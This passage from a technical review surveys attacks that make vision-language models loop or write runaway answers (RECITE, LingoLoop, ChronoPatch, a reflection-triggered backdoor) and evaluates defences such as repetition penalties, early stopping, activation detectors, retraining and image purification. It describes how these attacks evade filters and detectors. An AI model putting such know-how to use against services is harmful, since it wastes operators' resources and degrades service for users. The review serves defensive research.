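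Fu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. At all three, altered images produced 1,007 to 1,011 tokens on average, and clean ones 63 to 81. The team also tried top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability. Answers still averaged at least 1,017 tokens. Top-p sampling may even help a loop continue. Late in the example, "flowers" alone holds more than 90 per cent of the probability, so a top-p setting of 0.9 would rule out EOS.

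Random sampling weakened Hidden Tail on some models, so these results do not hold for every attack. Fu and colleagues also did not test temperatures above 1.

Lowering the score of the repeated word may not end the loop, because a similar word can take its place. Gao and colleagues found that while a model repeated "flowers", the scores of "flower" and "flow" rose as well. In the example, suppose a defence takes 9 points off "flowers" late in the loop, lowering its score to 5. "Flower" now has the highest score, 6, and EOS has only 2, so the model continues with "flower" instead of stopping.

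A defence could instead raise the score of EOS. To make EOS the most likely token, it would have to add just over 2 points early in the loop but more than 12 later. A fixed-size correction is therefore much more likely to work early.

### Full stops and internal states

Fu and colleagues presented the LingoLoop attack at ICLR 2026 in a paper that also studies where answers tend to end. They had four LVLMs describe 10,000 photographs and recorded each token's part of speech and the probability that EOS would come next. In all four models, EOS was much more likely after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs.

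Most answers end with a full stop, which may help explain why single-word loops last so long in RECITE. A model that only repeats "flowers" never reaches a full stop, whereas one that repeats a sentence may reach one in every round and get another chance to end.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B produced 844 tokens on average under an attack that made EOS less likely by the same amount everywhere. Concentrating the attack on the places where answers usually end raised the average modestly, to 927. Using statistics from the other three models gave averages of 901 to 921, so the models seem to share most of the pattern of where answers end.

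Fu and colleagues also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a token at each layer of a model. They measured the norm of each list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As they replaced more of the clean images in batches of 20 with images that cause loops, the average and variance of the norms fell, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. They conclude that loops are associated with a narrower range of internal states.

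The batch test is weak evidence for that conclusion. A batch average shifts gradually as one kind of image replaces another, so the steady trend shows little more than that the two kinds differ. Norms also measure how large states are, not how much they differ from each other, and small states can still vary a great deal.

A better test alters images only to make the norms smaller, without directly changing the probability of EOS. These images raised the average answer length from 68 tokens to 562, which suggests that the smaller norms are more than a side effect of looping. But combining this change with the one based on parts of speech gave an average of 964 tokens, not much more than the 927 from parts of speech alone. Refining the search further brought the average to the 1,024-token cap.

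Output length also varied between models. Under the same cap, the complete attack on MS-COCO photographs produced an average of 1,002 tokens on InstructBLIP, 798 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 554 on InternVL3-8B. All of these photographs normally produced fewer than 90 tokens.

Small norms were an unreliable warning sign of an attack when Fu and colleagues tested them on 50 clean and 50 altered images. A threshold that caught 88 per cent of the altered images also flagged 58 per cent of the clean ones, and one that flagged only 4 per cent of the clean images caught 38 per cent of the altered ones.

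The paper's false alarm rates are inconsistent with its description of the thresholds. It says the thresholds come from the average and standard deviation of the clean images, yet it reports that 36 per cent of the clean images fell more than one standard deviation below the average and 12 per cent more than two. Those figures cannot both be true of a set of numbers measured against its own average and standard deviation. Either the team counted false alarms on different images or the figures contain a mistake.

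### What text models add

The growing lead of a repeated token has a close parallel in text models. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model texts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After one repetition, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities rose with each further copy until they levelled off.

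Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even with random strings, but was stronger for sentences that were already probable. Models that always choose the most likely token produce such sentences, which helps explain why they get stuck so easily. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned a shortcut. After "The dog runs on the sand. The dog runs on the", it can copy "sand". The model is unlikely to be imitating human writing, because only 0.02 per cent of the sentences in its training text, a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeated the one before.

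*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes parts of text models that do this kind of copying. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. *Induction heads* are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. This is useful when a document mentions the same name many times, but in a loop, every round adds another example to copy.

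Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied individual neurons in four text models. Some became more active when repetition began and grew more active as it continued. Switching these neurons off reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. When they made these neurons more active in normal text, one model finished its sentence and then began copying what it had written earlier.

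Most of the repetition remained without these neurons, so a defence could not stop it just by turning them off. Making randomly chosen neurons more active also caused many texts to repeat. The link with induction heads is uncertain. The neurons and the heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not match closely in the other two models that Hiraoka and Inui compared. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which the neurons often respond to signals from induction heads.

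*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) attributes repetition in language models to distinct mechanisms. If that is right, repeated text in a prompt may affect a model somewhat differently from repetition that starts in its own answer, and Gao and colleagues' prompt test would be an imperfect substitute for an image attack.

LVLMs generate text with the same general type of language model, so self-reinforcement probably occurs in them too. The rising probabilities in RECITE fit this explanation, but the altered image was present throughout and may have contributed to the rise. The evidence from LVLMs covers their behaviour, token probabilities and the size of their hidden states. The evidence on repetition neurons and induction heads comes from text models, and Zhang and colleagues note that research on the causes of repetition has dealt mainly with text models.

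### Long answers that do not repeat

Much less is known about answers that become too long without looping. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an answer can be an exaggerated version of a normal one, which makes its cause hard to isolate. They mention two partial explanations from earlier research. Some tokens may steer the model into longer sequences because many other tokens lead to them, and irregular attention may make it drift between loosely related subjects. Neither explains why ChronoPatch lengthened LLaVA's answers with hardly any repetition.

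Some answers fall between the two types. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, InstructBLIP describes a picture of two children with teddy bears. The description starts with a plausible scene in a park, then lists many objects, including a laptop, a cake and a wheelchair, and then repeats about 35 of them in the same order. The list looks varied for a hundred tokens or more.

Software takes longer to recognise a loop when the repeated passage is longer. A detector that waits for $k$ copies of a $u$-token passage needs about $ku$ tokens. Six copies of a two-token word take 12 tokens, while six copies of a 150-token list take 900. Fu and colleagues tested a filter on 50 outputs with long-sentence loops. The filter looked for short sequences that occurred more than five times in an output. It caught 68 per cent of the outputs when it looked for three-token sequences, but only 36 per cent with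 seven-token sequences.

Once software has found a loop, the operator does not need to know what caused it, which is useful because the cause is hard to identify. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 of the repetitive answers and told them that something had gone wrong. Both models attributed the repetition to an internal fault every time, even when they also had the altered image. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens for harmful content, rated all 50 cases safe because its categories do not include wasted computation.

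The persistence tests suggest that cutting off a loop at 500 tokens would rarely interrupt an answer that was about to recover. They do not justify stopping every answer of that length, because all the answers in the tests came from attacks. An ordinary request to transcribe a long table can produce 500 useful tokens and a lot of legitimate repetition.

A repetition filter would miss a long, varied answer. Such an answer still contains full stops, where the model is normally most likely to produce the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so a defence could raise the EOS score there as the answer grows. The operator would not need to know why the answer had become so long, but the defence would also shorten long descriptions that users had asked for.

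## Defences inside the model: repetition penalties, early stopping and retraining

While the model is generating an answer, its operator can have the software lower the scores of words already used, or cut the answer off when it becomes repetitive. The operator can also retrain the model to repeat itself less. These defences don't depend on recognising an altered image, so they can also help when the attack is in the model itself. Gu and colleagues describe such a backdoor in vision-language models for driving. Its trigger is a certain pattern of reflections in the camera image, which an image filter would detect only as a reflection. When the pattern appears, the model answers at abnormal length.

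### The standard repetition penalty

Most software for running language models includes a repetition penalty. At each step, it lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. If $z_i$ is the score of such a token and $r$ the strength of the penalty, the usual rule is

$$z_i'=\begin{cases} z_i/r & \text{if } z_i>0\\ r\,z_i & \text{if } z_i\le 0\end{cases}$$

A strength of 1 changes nothing, and typical settings are only slightly higher. The rule treats negative scores separately because dividing them by $r$ would raise them toward zero.

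In the earlier invented example of a model that keeps repeating "flowers", a penalty of 1.2 changes only that word's score, because no other word has appeared so far.

| Stage | Token | Score, before and after | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | flowers | 4 to 3.3 | 66.5% to 50.5% |
| Early | flower | 3 | 24.5% to 36.2% |
| Early | EOS | 2 | 9.0% to 13.3% |
| Late | flowers | 14 to 11.7 | 99.97% to 99.65% |
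| Late | flower | 6 | 0.03% to 0.34% |
| Late | EOS | 2 | 0.0006% to 0.006% |

Late in the loop, the penalty makes the end-of-sequence (EOS) token ten times as likely, but the chance that the answer ends within the next 2,000 tokens is still only about 12 per cent. If the model always picks the most likely token, the penalty does not change the output at either stage, because "flowers" still has the highest score.

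A much stronger penalty would not solve the problem either. At a strength above 2.33, the late score of "flowers" falls below 6 and the model writes "flower" instead. Both words are then penalised, so "flowers" scores highest again. The standard rule penalises a token that has appeared once as much as one that has appeared five hundred times. In this example, EOS scores highest only at a strength above 7, which would badly degrade ordinary text. Some software offers a frequency penalty, which grows during a loop because it subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence, but the model can still switch from the repeated word to related ones.

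The same setting can also act more strongly on a model whose scores happen to run higher. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 14, 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as 24, 16 and 12. But a penalty of 1.2 takes 2.3 points off a score of 14 and 4 points off a score of 24.

A repetition penalty also harms ordinary answers because it penalises necessary repetition as well as loops. After a single sentence, it has lowered the scores of "the", the comma and the full stop. Models usually end an answer just after a full stop, so penalising full stops might even delay the end of the answer.

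### Penalties against attacked images

Fu and colleagues tested penalties on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 100 MS-COCO photographs and a cap of 1,024 tokens. They also tried a stricter rule that forbids any two-token sequence from appearing twice in an answer. The average lengths, in tokens, were:

| Setting | Clean | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1.05 (default) | 68 | 328 | 1,024 |
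| Penalty 1.10 | 66 | 265 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.15 | 81 | 445 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.05, no repeated pairs | 207 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

No setting shortened the LingoLoop answers. The ban on repeated pairs tripled the length of clean answers, raised their energy use by a factor of 2.8 and pushed Verbose Images, until then the weaker attack, to the cap every time. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot repeat itself switches to other phrasing and so writes more. The penalty on full stops may also contribute.

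The last row also shows that LingoLoop can produce long answers without a literal loop, since a 1,024-token answer in which no pair occurs twice cannot be one. Presumably the part of the attack that makes EOS less likely was enough to keep these answers going. A defence that only prevents repetition then turns a repetitive long answer into a varied one that costs the operator just as much.

Gao and colleagues were also pessimistic after varying the temperature and repetition penalty under RECITE. They found that a penalty slightly lowers the repeated token's score at first, but the repeated text in the context soon outweighs this effect.

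Xing and colleagues got better results against ChronoPatch. They tested a repetition penalty of 1.2 on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images per model. It shortened answers to attacked images by 45 per cent on Qwen3-VL-8B and 66 per cent on InternVL3-8B.

The paper does not give the undefended lengths for these 100 pairs, so the remaining amplification can only be estimated. In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL's answers under attack averaged 938 tokens, 2.3 times the clean length of 403. A 45 per cent cut would leave about 512 tokens, or 1.3 times the clean length. For InternVL3, the factor would fall from 4.2 to about 1.4. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-VL's undefended increase in length, giving 133 per cent in one place and 111 per cent in another. With the lower figure, the remaining factor would be about 1.15.

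The penalty also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. If the models always chose the most likely token here, as they did in the paper's main tests, the penalty must have caused every change. Qwen3-VL's longer answers give the penalty more chances to alter a word, but length explains only part of the gap. At InternVL3's rate of change per token, about 69 of Qwen3-VL's answers would have changed.

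A changed answer may be no worse, since one different word near the beginning can alter everything after it. Xing and colleagues did not grade the answers, but they report that clean answers became 4 per cent shorter on Qwen3-VL and 7 per cent longer on InternVL3. An operator who looked only at average length would have thought the penalty hardly affected ordinary users.

### Why the tests disagree

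The attacks differ in how easily a small change in token scores can cut the long answer short. RECITE steers the model into a chosen repetition, whose lead over other tokens then grows. ChronoPatch keeps any patch that makes the answer longer, and such a patch may leave the model only slightly favouring the tokens that lead to a long answer. This would also explain why the repetition penalty worked so well on Qwen3-VL, even though most of the attacked text there was not repetitive.

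The settings differed too. Xing and colleagues made their images without any control on repetition and then applied a penalty of 1.2, while Fu and colleagues raised the penalty from a default of 1.05 to at most 1.15. The three teams also used different models, and the effect of a given penalty depends on the scores the model assigns to tokens. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is impossible to say which matters most.

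The ChronoPatch result is probably optimistic, because the attacker searched for patches with the penalty switched off. On a service that always applies a penalty, the search would measure answer lengths with it in place and keep the patches that still worked, even if the attacker did not know the defence existed. Repeating the search with the penalty switched on would be easy, but Xing and colleagues do not report doing so.

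An operator still has to choose a strength. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe RAP, a method for doing this on text models. It measures the model's task performance $P$ and the share of repetition $R$ at each setting, then picks the setting with the highest value of

$$P\,(1-R)^3$$

Suppose a weak penalty gives a performance of 0.80 with 10 per cent repetition, and a stronger one gives 0.76 with 2 per cent. Their RAP scores are 0.58 and 0.72, so the stronger penalty is better by this measure. RAP addresses accidental repetition, but an operator could use it against attacks by measuring performance on ordinary images and repetition on attacked ones. It would still miss long answers that do not repeat.

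### RECITE's sliding-window penalty

The standard penalty does not grow as a loop continues, so Gao and colleagues propose one that does. At each step, the software counts how often each sequence of $k$ tokens occurs in the most recent $W$ tokens. It finds the highest count, $f_{\max}$, and rescales the scores of the tokens in that sequence. If the window reads "dog runs dog runs dog runs dog runs" and $k$ is 2, "dog runs" occurs four times, so $f_{\max}$ is 4 and the scores of "dog" and "runs" change.

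The paper prints the rescaling rule as

$$l'=l\,(1+\alpha f_{\max})$$

where $l$ is the old score, $l'$ the new one and $\alpha$ a scaling factor. With a positive $\alpha$, the formula does the opposite of what the text describes. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $f_{\max}$ is 5, a score of 8 rises to 12 and the repeated token becomes more likely.

A negative $\alpha$ fixes this for positive scores ($-0.1$ would lower the 8 to 4), but it would also raise a score of $-8$ to $-4$. No single value of $\alpha$ lowers both positive and negative scores, which is why the standard penalty has two cases. The defence did shorten answers in the experiments, so the code presumably differs from the formula or uses a negative $\alpha$. The text gives no values for $\alpha$, $W$ or $k$, although a chart compares several configurations. Anyone who implements the defence from the printed formula should first check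 whether it raises or lowers scores.

With $\alpha$ at $-0.1$, the late score of "flowers" in the earlier example falls from 14 to 7 when the count reaches 5, and to 5.6 at a count of 6, which is below the score of 6 for "flower". The penalty eventually outweighs the repeated token's growing lead, which a standard penalty of 1.2 never does. But the model can still switch to "flower", and the rule would not penalise that word until it belonged to the most frequent sequence in the window.

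Gao and colleagues report that the defence cut the average length of attacked answers by more than 50 per cent, and by up to 95 per cent for some samples. Halving a 2,048-token answer would still leave 1,024 tokens, about 26 times LLaVA-7B's normal 40, while a 95 per cent cut would leave about 100. The average matters more to an operator than the best case, and it suggests that many answers remained very long.

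The team also tested the defence on ordinary requests, where the average answer went from 36.22 to 36.24 tokens on InstructBLIP-7B, from 41.84 to 40.10 on LLaVA-7B and from 49.82 to 48.54 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gao and colleagues conclude that the defence has almost no effect on normal requests, but they compared only the length of the answers, not their quality or wording. In ChronoPatch's trial, average length changed by 4 per cent even though 94 of 100 answers were altered, so a small change in average length is weak evidence that the answers stayed the same.

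The requests were also easy, because a 40-token caption contains hardly any repetition to penalise. A transcribed timetable or price list repeats the same few words in every row, so a penalty that grows with each repetition could replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues themselves call the penalty aggressive and expect it to affect some legitimate requests.

### Stopping an answer that repeats

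Early stopping ends an answer once it contains too much repetition, without changing the token scores. Xing and colleagues tested a rule based on Rep-4, the share of four-token sequences that repeat earlier ones. The rule stops the answer when Rep-4 reaches 30 per cent in the last 128 tokens.

A window of 128 tokens contains 125 four-token sequences, so the rule stops the answer after 38 repeats. If the software checks after every token, it stops a loop of one word after 42 tokens and a loop of a 20-token sentence after 61, or about three copies. Both are far below a cap of 1,024 tokens.

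On the same 100 pairs per model, early stopping cut the average length of attacked answers by 27 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 36 per cent on InternVL3. It stopped only 29 of the 100 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3. Applied to the answer lengths in the main experiment, these cuts would leave an amplification of roughly 1.7 for Qwen3-VL and 2.7 for InternVL3, much higher than with the repetition penalty.

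The Qwen3-VL figures are consistent with each other. The 29 stopped answers would each have lost about 870 tokens, so the rule cut them off within about the first 160. The InternVL3 figures are inconsistent, because the average could fall by 36 per cent only if each of the 26 stopped answers lost about 1,400 tokens, and the cap was 1,024. If the count of 26 is right and the other answers were as long as in the main experiment, the remaining factor was at least 3.1.

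It is also surprising that the rule stopped so few of InternVL3's answers, because Rep-4 averaged 66 per cent over its attacked answers in the main experiment. At that average, even if the 26 stopped answers had consisted entirely of repetition, the other 74 would have averaged about 54 per cent. The 100 held-out answers may have been shorter and less repetitive than those in the main experiment, which would explain both surprising results. Alternatively, InternVL3 may have repeated long passages, which a 128-token window cannot detect. The paper does not give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

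For ordinary users, early stopping has an advantage over a penalty because it leaves answers that never reach the threshold unchanged. But a clean answer that reaches it loses its ending, and Xing and colleagues do not say how many did. The risk is probably greater on InternVL3, whose clean answers were more repetitive than Qwen3-VL's, so some may well come close to the 30 per cent threshold.

Software could also interrupt the repetition and let the model continue. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe WSC, which does this for text models that write out long reasoning. When a classifier finds several repetitive passages in a row, WSC cuts the text there, adds a phrase that prompts the model to reconsider, and gives it a fixed number of tokens to finish. A user would get a complete answer instead of a truncated one. The model might start to loop again if an altered image is still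 in the context, so the token limit is essential.

### Text that a repetition rule misses

The Rep-4 rule's definition creates blind spots. The table below applies the 30 per cent threshold to 128-token windows, each filled with a different kind of text. The figures are calculations that assume the text has no other repetition.

| Text in the window | Rep-4 | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| One word, repeated | 99% | Yes |
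| A 20-token sentence, repeated exactly | 84% | Yes |
| The same sentence with one new token in each copy | about 67% | Yes |
| The same sentence with every fifth token new | about 17% | No |
| An 87-token passage, repeated exactly | 30.4% | Just |
| A 150-token list, repeated exactly | 0% | No |

The rule still catches loops with small variations, because one changed token affects only the four sequences that contain it. It fails when changes are spread evenly through the sentence, since most sequences then contain something new. It also misses any exact loop longer than 87 tokens, such as InstructBLIP's repeated list of about 35 objects under LingoLoop.

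A wider window catches longer loops but reacts more slowly to short ones. With 512 tokens and the same threshold, the rule would detect exact loops of up to 356 tokens, but would let a single word repeat about 156 times before it stopped the answer. An operator can avoid this trade-off by running both windows at once, since counting short sequences takes very little computing time compared with running the model. However, each extra window makes the rule more likely to cut off a legitimate table.

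The sliding-window penalty has the same weakness, because it counts repetition only when its window holds at least two copies of a passage. The standard penalty usually considers the whole answer, so the length of the loop does not matter, but it does not stop a model from continuing with words it has not used yet. No window or threshold helps against varied text. LLaVA's longer answers under ChronoPatch contained so little repetition that a threshold low enough to catch them would also stop a large share of normal answers.

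### Watching the model's activations

Software with access to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can check them for signs of a loop. A loop may look the same internally even when its wording varies. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for text models based on this idea. The paper defines a loop broadly, as output that keeps repeating highly similar passages until it reaches the output cap. In one example, Llama-2 repeatedly explains how to create a database table, changing only the table's name.

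The team first collected 2,388 prompts that made eight text models loop, including Llama-3 and GPT-4o. They capped responses at 2,000 tokens in their first tests because more than 99.7 per cent of the responses in a collection of real conversations were shorter. They read Llama-2's answers that had reached the cap and found repeated content in all of them. The prompts in these tests were strings of random tokens, so the finding does not show that long answers to sensible questions always repeat.

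The team found that looping models have similar activation patterns, and trained a small neural network, RecurrentDetector, to recognise these patterns during generation. In tests on six open models, it classified 95.24 per cent of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of loops a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.87. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that it adds 0.36 milliseconds of delay. They also describe a similarity test that stops generation when the current state is almost the same as an earlier one.

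The high accuracy partly reflects the mix of test cases. If all three figures come from the same pooled set, only about 19 per cent of the cases were loops, and the detector found roughly 86 per cent of them. On a real service, attacks would be much rarer. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the false alarm rate applied to whole answers, the detector would stop about 26 legitimate answers and slightly less than one attack, on average, per 1,000 requests. An operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by using an alarm only to trigger a second check or to lower that answer's priority.

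Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker might evade the detector with a loop that repeats the same idea in different words. They also point out that the detector needs the model's internal states, so it cannot run on closed services such as GPT-4. Outside researchers and customers therefore cannot use it on those services, but a provider has full access to its own model and could install such a detector.

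RecurrentDetector does not seem to have been tested on an LVLM. The nearest evidence is that the size of hidden states was an unreliable sign of LingoLoop, which is discouraging but doesn't settle whether a trained detector would work. Fu and colleagues reduced each answer to a single average, while RecurrentDetector learns from the pattern of activations. The detector would probably need training on loops caused by images, since its training examples came from text prompts.

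### Training against repetition

Penalties and detectors act on a model that already tends to repeat itself. Training can try to weaken the tendency. The best-known method for text models is unlikelihood training, which researchers introduced in 2019. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that really comes next. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving a high probability to earlier tokens that do not belong there. For one position, the quantity to minimise is

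$$-\log p(x)-\beta\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the correct next token, $C$ the set of earlier tokens other than $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If the model gives a wrong earlier token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds 2.3. The method thus corrects the model most strongly when it is confident about repeating itself, which is the situation in a late loop.

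This version trains the model only on human-written text, which rarely contains long loops. A second version therefore has the model generate whole passages during training and penalises the sequences it repeats, which takes much more computing. Zhang and colleagues report that using both versions on a text model reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences from 44.2 to 1.3 per cent and increased the number of different tokens it used by 77 per cent. They also cite a later argument that such penalties may not fully correct the skewed probabilities behind repetition.

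Other methods reduce how much the model copies. HAPAX, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, excludes from training any token that the model could have predicted by copying earlier text. Models trained this way copied 66 per cent less and did better than ordinary models on 13 of 21 tasks that involved learning from examples in the prompt. They did not do better on the other eight, and copying is often useful. For example, an LVLM that reads invoices has to write the same company name or price many times, and a model that avoids repetition may get them wrong.

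These methods all target accidental repetition, whereas adversarial training targets the attack itself. It generates altered images during training and teaches the model to give its normal answer to them. In principle this could also help with long answers that do not repeat, because the model learns when to stop as well as what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues mention one such method that restored speed under attack for agents on small devices, but they mention none for the long text answers of an LVLM.

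At RECITE's speed, making one set of 100,000 training images would take about 420 to 1,700 hours on a single GPU. The model changes during training, and images made for an early version may no longer work on a later one, so the operator would have to make new ones repeatedly. A model trained on RECITE images might also remain vulnerable to LingoLoop or ChronoPatch, which lengthen answers in different ways.

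As of 2026, no published study appears to have tested unlikelihood training or adversarial training on an LVLM under a resource consumption attack. In a 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues found few defences built specifically against runaway generation in multimodal models. They describe PD3F, a defence for text services that raises the score of the EOS token. In theory, this could shorten varied answers as well as repetitive ones.

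Another drawback of retraining an open model is that anyone can download the new weights and use them to make new attack images. This takes about a minute per image unless the retraining has made the attack harder.

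## Defences that inspect or alter the input

Before the model processes a request, an operator can also check it for signs of an attack or alter the image enough to disrupt one. Neither method changes the model's weights or token scores, so a company that rents access to someone else's model can use either. Whether they work depends on where in the request the attack is and how easily a small change to the image disrupts it.

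### Checking the text of a request

One common filter for text attacks measures perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable their tokens are under a language model, exceeds some threshold. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though each token had been one of four equally likely choices. The filter catches many automated text attacks because they search for any string of tokens that has the desired effect, and the result is usually gibberish, which has high perplexity.

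Gao and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on RECITE, scoring prompts with two language models. Benign prompts averaged about 200 with both models, while prompts optimised as text attacks averaged 5,104 with one and 17,212 with the other. The prompts that accompanied RECITE's images averaged about 40.

RECITE changes only the pixels, and the filter never scores the image. The same ordinary question with an unaltered photograph would get exactly the same perplexity, so no threshold could separate the two. The low figure is therefore not evidence for the team's claim that RECITE is hard to detect. RECITE's prompts probably scored lower than the benign ones because the team drew its comparison text from exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks, which are less predictable than a request to describe a picture.

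The team also asked a language model to judge whether a prompt showed signs of an attack. With an 80 per cent recognition threshold, the judge detected the text attacks but missed RECITE, again because "Describe this picture" contains nothing suspicious. The paper reports only whether the judge detected each kind of attack, not the exact rates or how many harmless prompts the judge flagged.

Checking the prompt can miss an attack even when the attack is in the text. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes ReasoningBomb, which uses natural-looking prompts to make reasoning models write extremely long responses. It evaded 99.8 per cent of input checks, 98.7 per cent of output checks and 98.4 per cent of checks on both together.

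A judge that also receives the image might help, but only if it checks for wasted computation, which Llama Guard 3 Vision did not. A judge that generates text could also be attacked. The survey lists an attack that made such guard models produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens. An operator can limit this risk by restricting the judge's output to a one-word verdict.

A detector that checks the pixels for alterations would be a more direct defence, but published tests of one against Verbose Images or its successors are hard to find. It would have to recognise both the faint, image-wide changes of Verbose Images and the small patches of ChronoPatch. Gu and colleagues mention methods that locate and remove patches. These might work against ChronoPatch, but researchers have tested them against attacks that hide objects from object-detection models, not attacks that cause delay.

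### Compressing, blurring and resizing

An operator can slightly alter every image instead of deciding which ones are malicious. Attackers usually tune their changes to the exact pixel values the model receives, so a small alteration may disrupt the attack while leaving the image's content recognisable.

JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the fine ones most heavily, which can erase a faint alteration. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel largely cancel out. Random resizing with padding scales the image to a slightly different size and places it at a random position on a blank background. The altered pixels then no longer line up with the image encoder's patches.

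Feature quantisation, also called feature squeezing, rounds values to fewer levels. Suppose it reduces the 256 possible values of a pixel to 8 levels, each covering 32 values. A change of 8 then disappears about three times in four. Otherwise the pixel crosses into the next level, and the change becomes larger.

Xing and colleagues applied these four transformations to ChronoPatch's images on Qwen3-VL-8B. The increases below are relative to clean images.

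| Transformation | Rise in length | Rise in time | Length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.7% | 142.4% | 2.11 |
| Random resizing and padding | 67.9% | 74.6% | 1.68 |
| JPEG compression | 59.2% | 67.1% | 1.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.0% | 61.1% | 1.56 |
| Feature quantisation | 45.5% | 49.7% | 1.45 |

After the transformations, 41 to 61 per cent of the length added by the attack remained, and the total length of attacked answers fell by 20 to 31 per cent. The transformations were about as effective as early stopping on the same model and clearly less effective than the repetition penalty. Xing and colleagues recommend combining such transformations with controls on generation but report no test of a combination.

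The top row of the table seems to mix two experiments. The 110.7 per cent rise in length matches the paper's result for patches covering 3 per cent of the image, but the 142.4 per cent rise in time matches the main test, which allowed 5 per cent. If the transformed images came from the main test, the baseline for length should be 132.5 per cent, and the transformations removed somewhat more of the effect than the table shows. If they came from the test with smaller patches, the paper overstates how much time the transformations saved.

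The attack in ChronoPatch may also be unusually hard for these transformations to stop. They work best on faint changes to the input, and ChronoPatch's patches can be strong enough for a person to notice.

Compression had little effect on the length of ordinary answers. When Xing and colleagues compressed clean MS-COCO photographs in the main test, Qwen3-VL's answers became 1.6 per cent shorter, but LLaVA's answers to compressed ImageNet photographs became 12 per cent longer. They do not report whether any of the descriptions became less accurate.

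An operator could also use compression to detect an attack, by running the model on both the original input and a compressed copy and comparing the lengths of the answers. But a difference in length appears only after the model has generated much of the long answer, and by then the attack has used the resources the operator wanted to save.

### Redrawing the image with a generative model

Purification goes further and uses a generative model to reconstruct the image. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes the two processes involved. A forward process adds random noise to an image in steps, and a reverse process removes it again. After $t$ steps, the noisy image is

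$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the steps continue. A purifier stops while the main shapes are still recognisable and then runs the reverse process. The diffusion model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so ideally it restores the dog and leaves out the attacker's pattern.

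If pixel values run from $-1$ to 1 and the purifier stops adding noise when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.06 here, so the noise is roughly five times as large. A pattern coordinated across thousands of pixels can still partly survive this. Adding more noise would hide the pattern better but would also destroy more of the picture's detail, which the purifier would have to fill in.

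The tests of purifiers against latency attacks come from object detection. A detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture, usually several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes to compare. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that a latency attack raises the detector's confidence in most of its boxes, so that they pass the first filter and NMS has many more boxes to compare.

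*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) examined how practical such attacks are. Gu and colleagues report that it tested a diffusion purifier called PDM-Pure against four of them. On the detector YOLOv8n, attacked images left between 152 and 300 boxes after NMS. Purification reduced this to 5, the same number as for a clean image. JPEG compression did nearly as well on YOLOv8n, except against one attack, which still left 55 boxes. On a newer detector, a different attack left 64 boxes after compression.

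These results are encouraging, but they count the boxes left after NMS, which does not show how many went in or how much work the step did. The software also discarded any boxes beyond 300. Another defence in the survey, which resizes the image, cut measured NMS time by 90.18 per cent on an attacked detector. The purifier was not tested against an adaptive attack. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that the attacks themselves had very little harmful effect in realistic deployments.

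Some of this should carry over to LVLMs. A purifier processes the image before the next model receives it, so it runs the same way whether that model draws boxes or writes text. Gu and colleagues doubt that purification would work on verbose images and malicious prompts, because they think the harmful content lies in the meaning rather than the pixels. That is true of prompts, but Verbose Images works by changing pixel values by at most 8, and purifiers are meant to remove that kind of pattern. The survey mentions a purifier designed for the inputs of vision-language models, but its developers tested it only against attacks that cause wrong answers.

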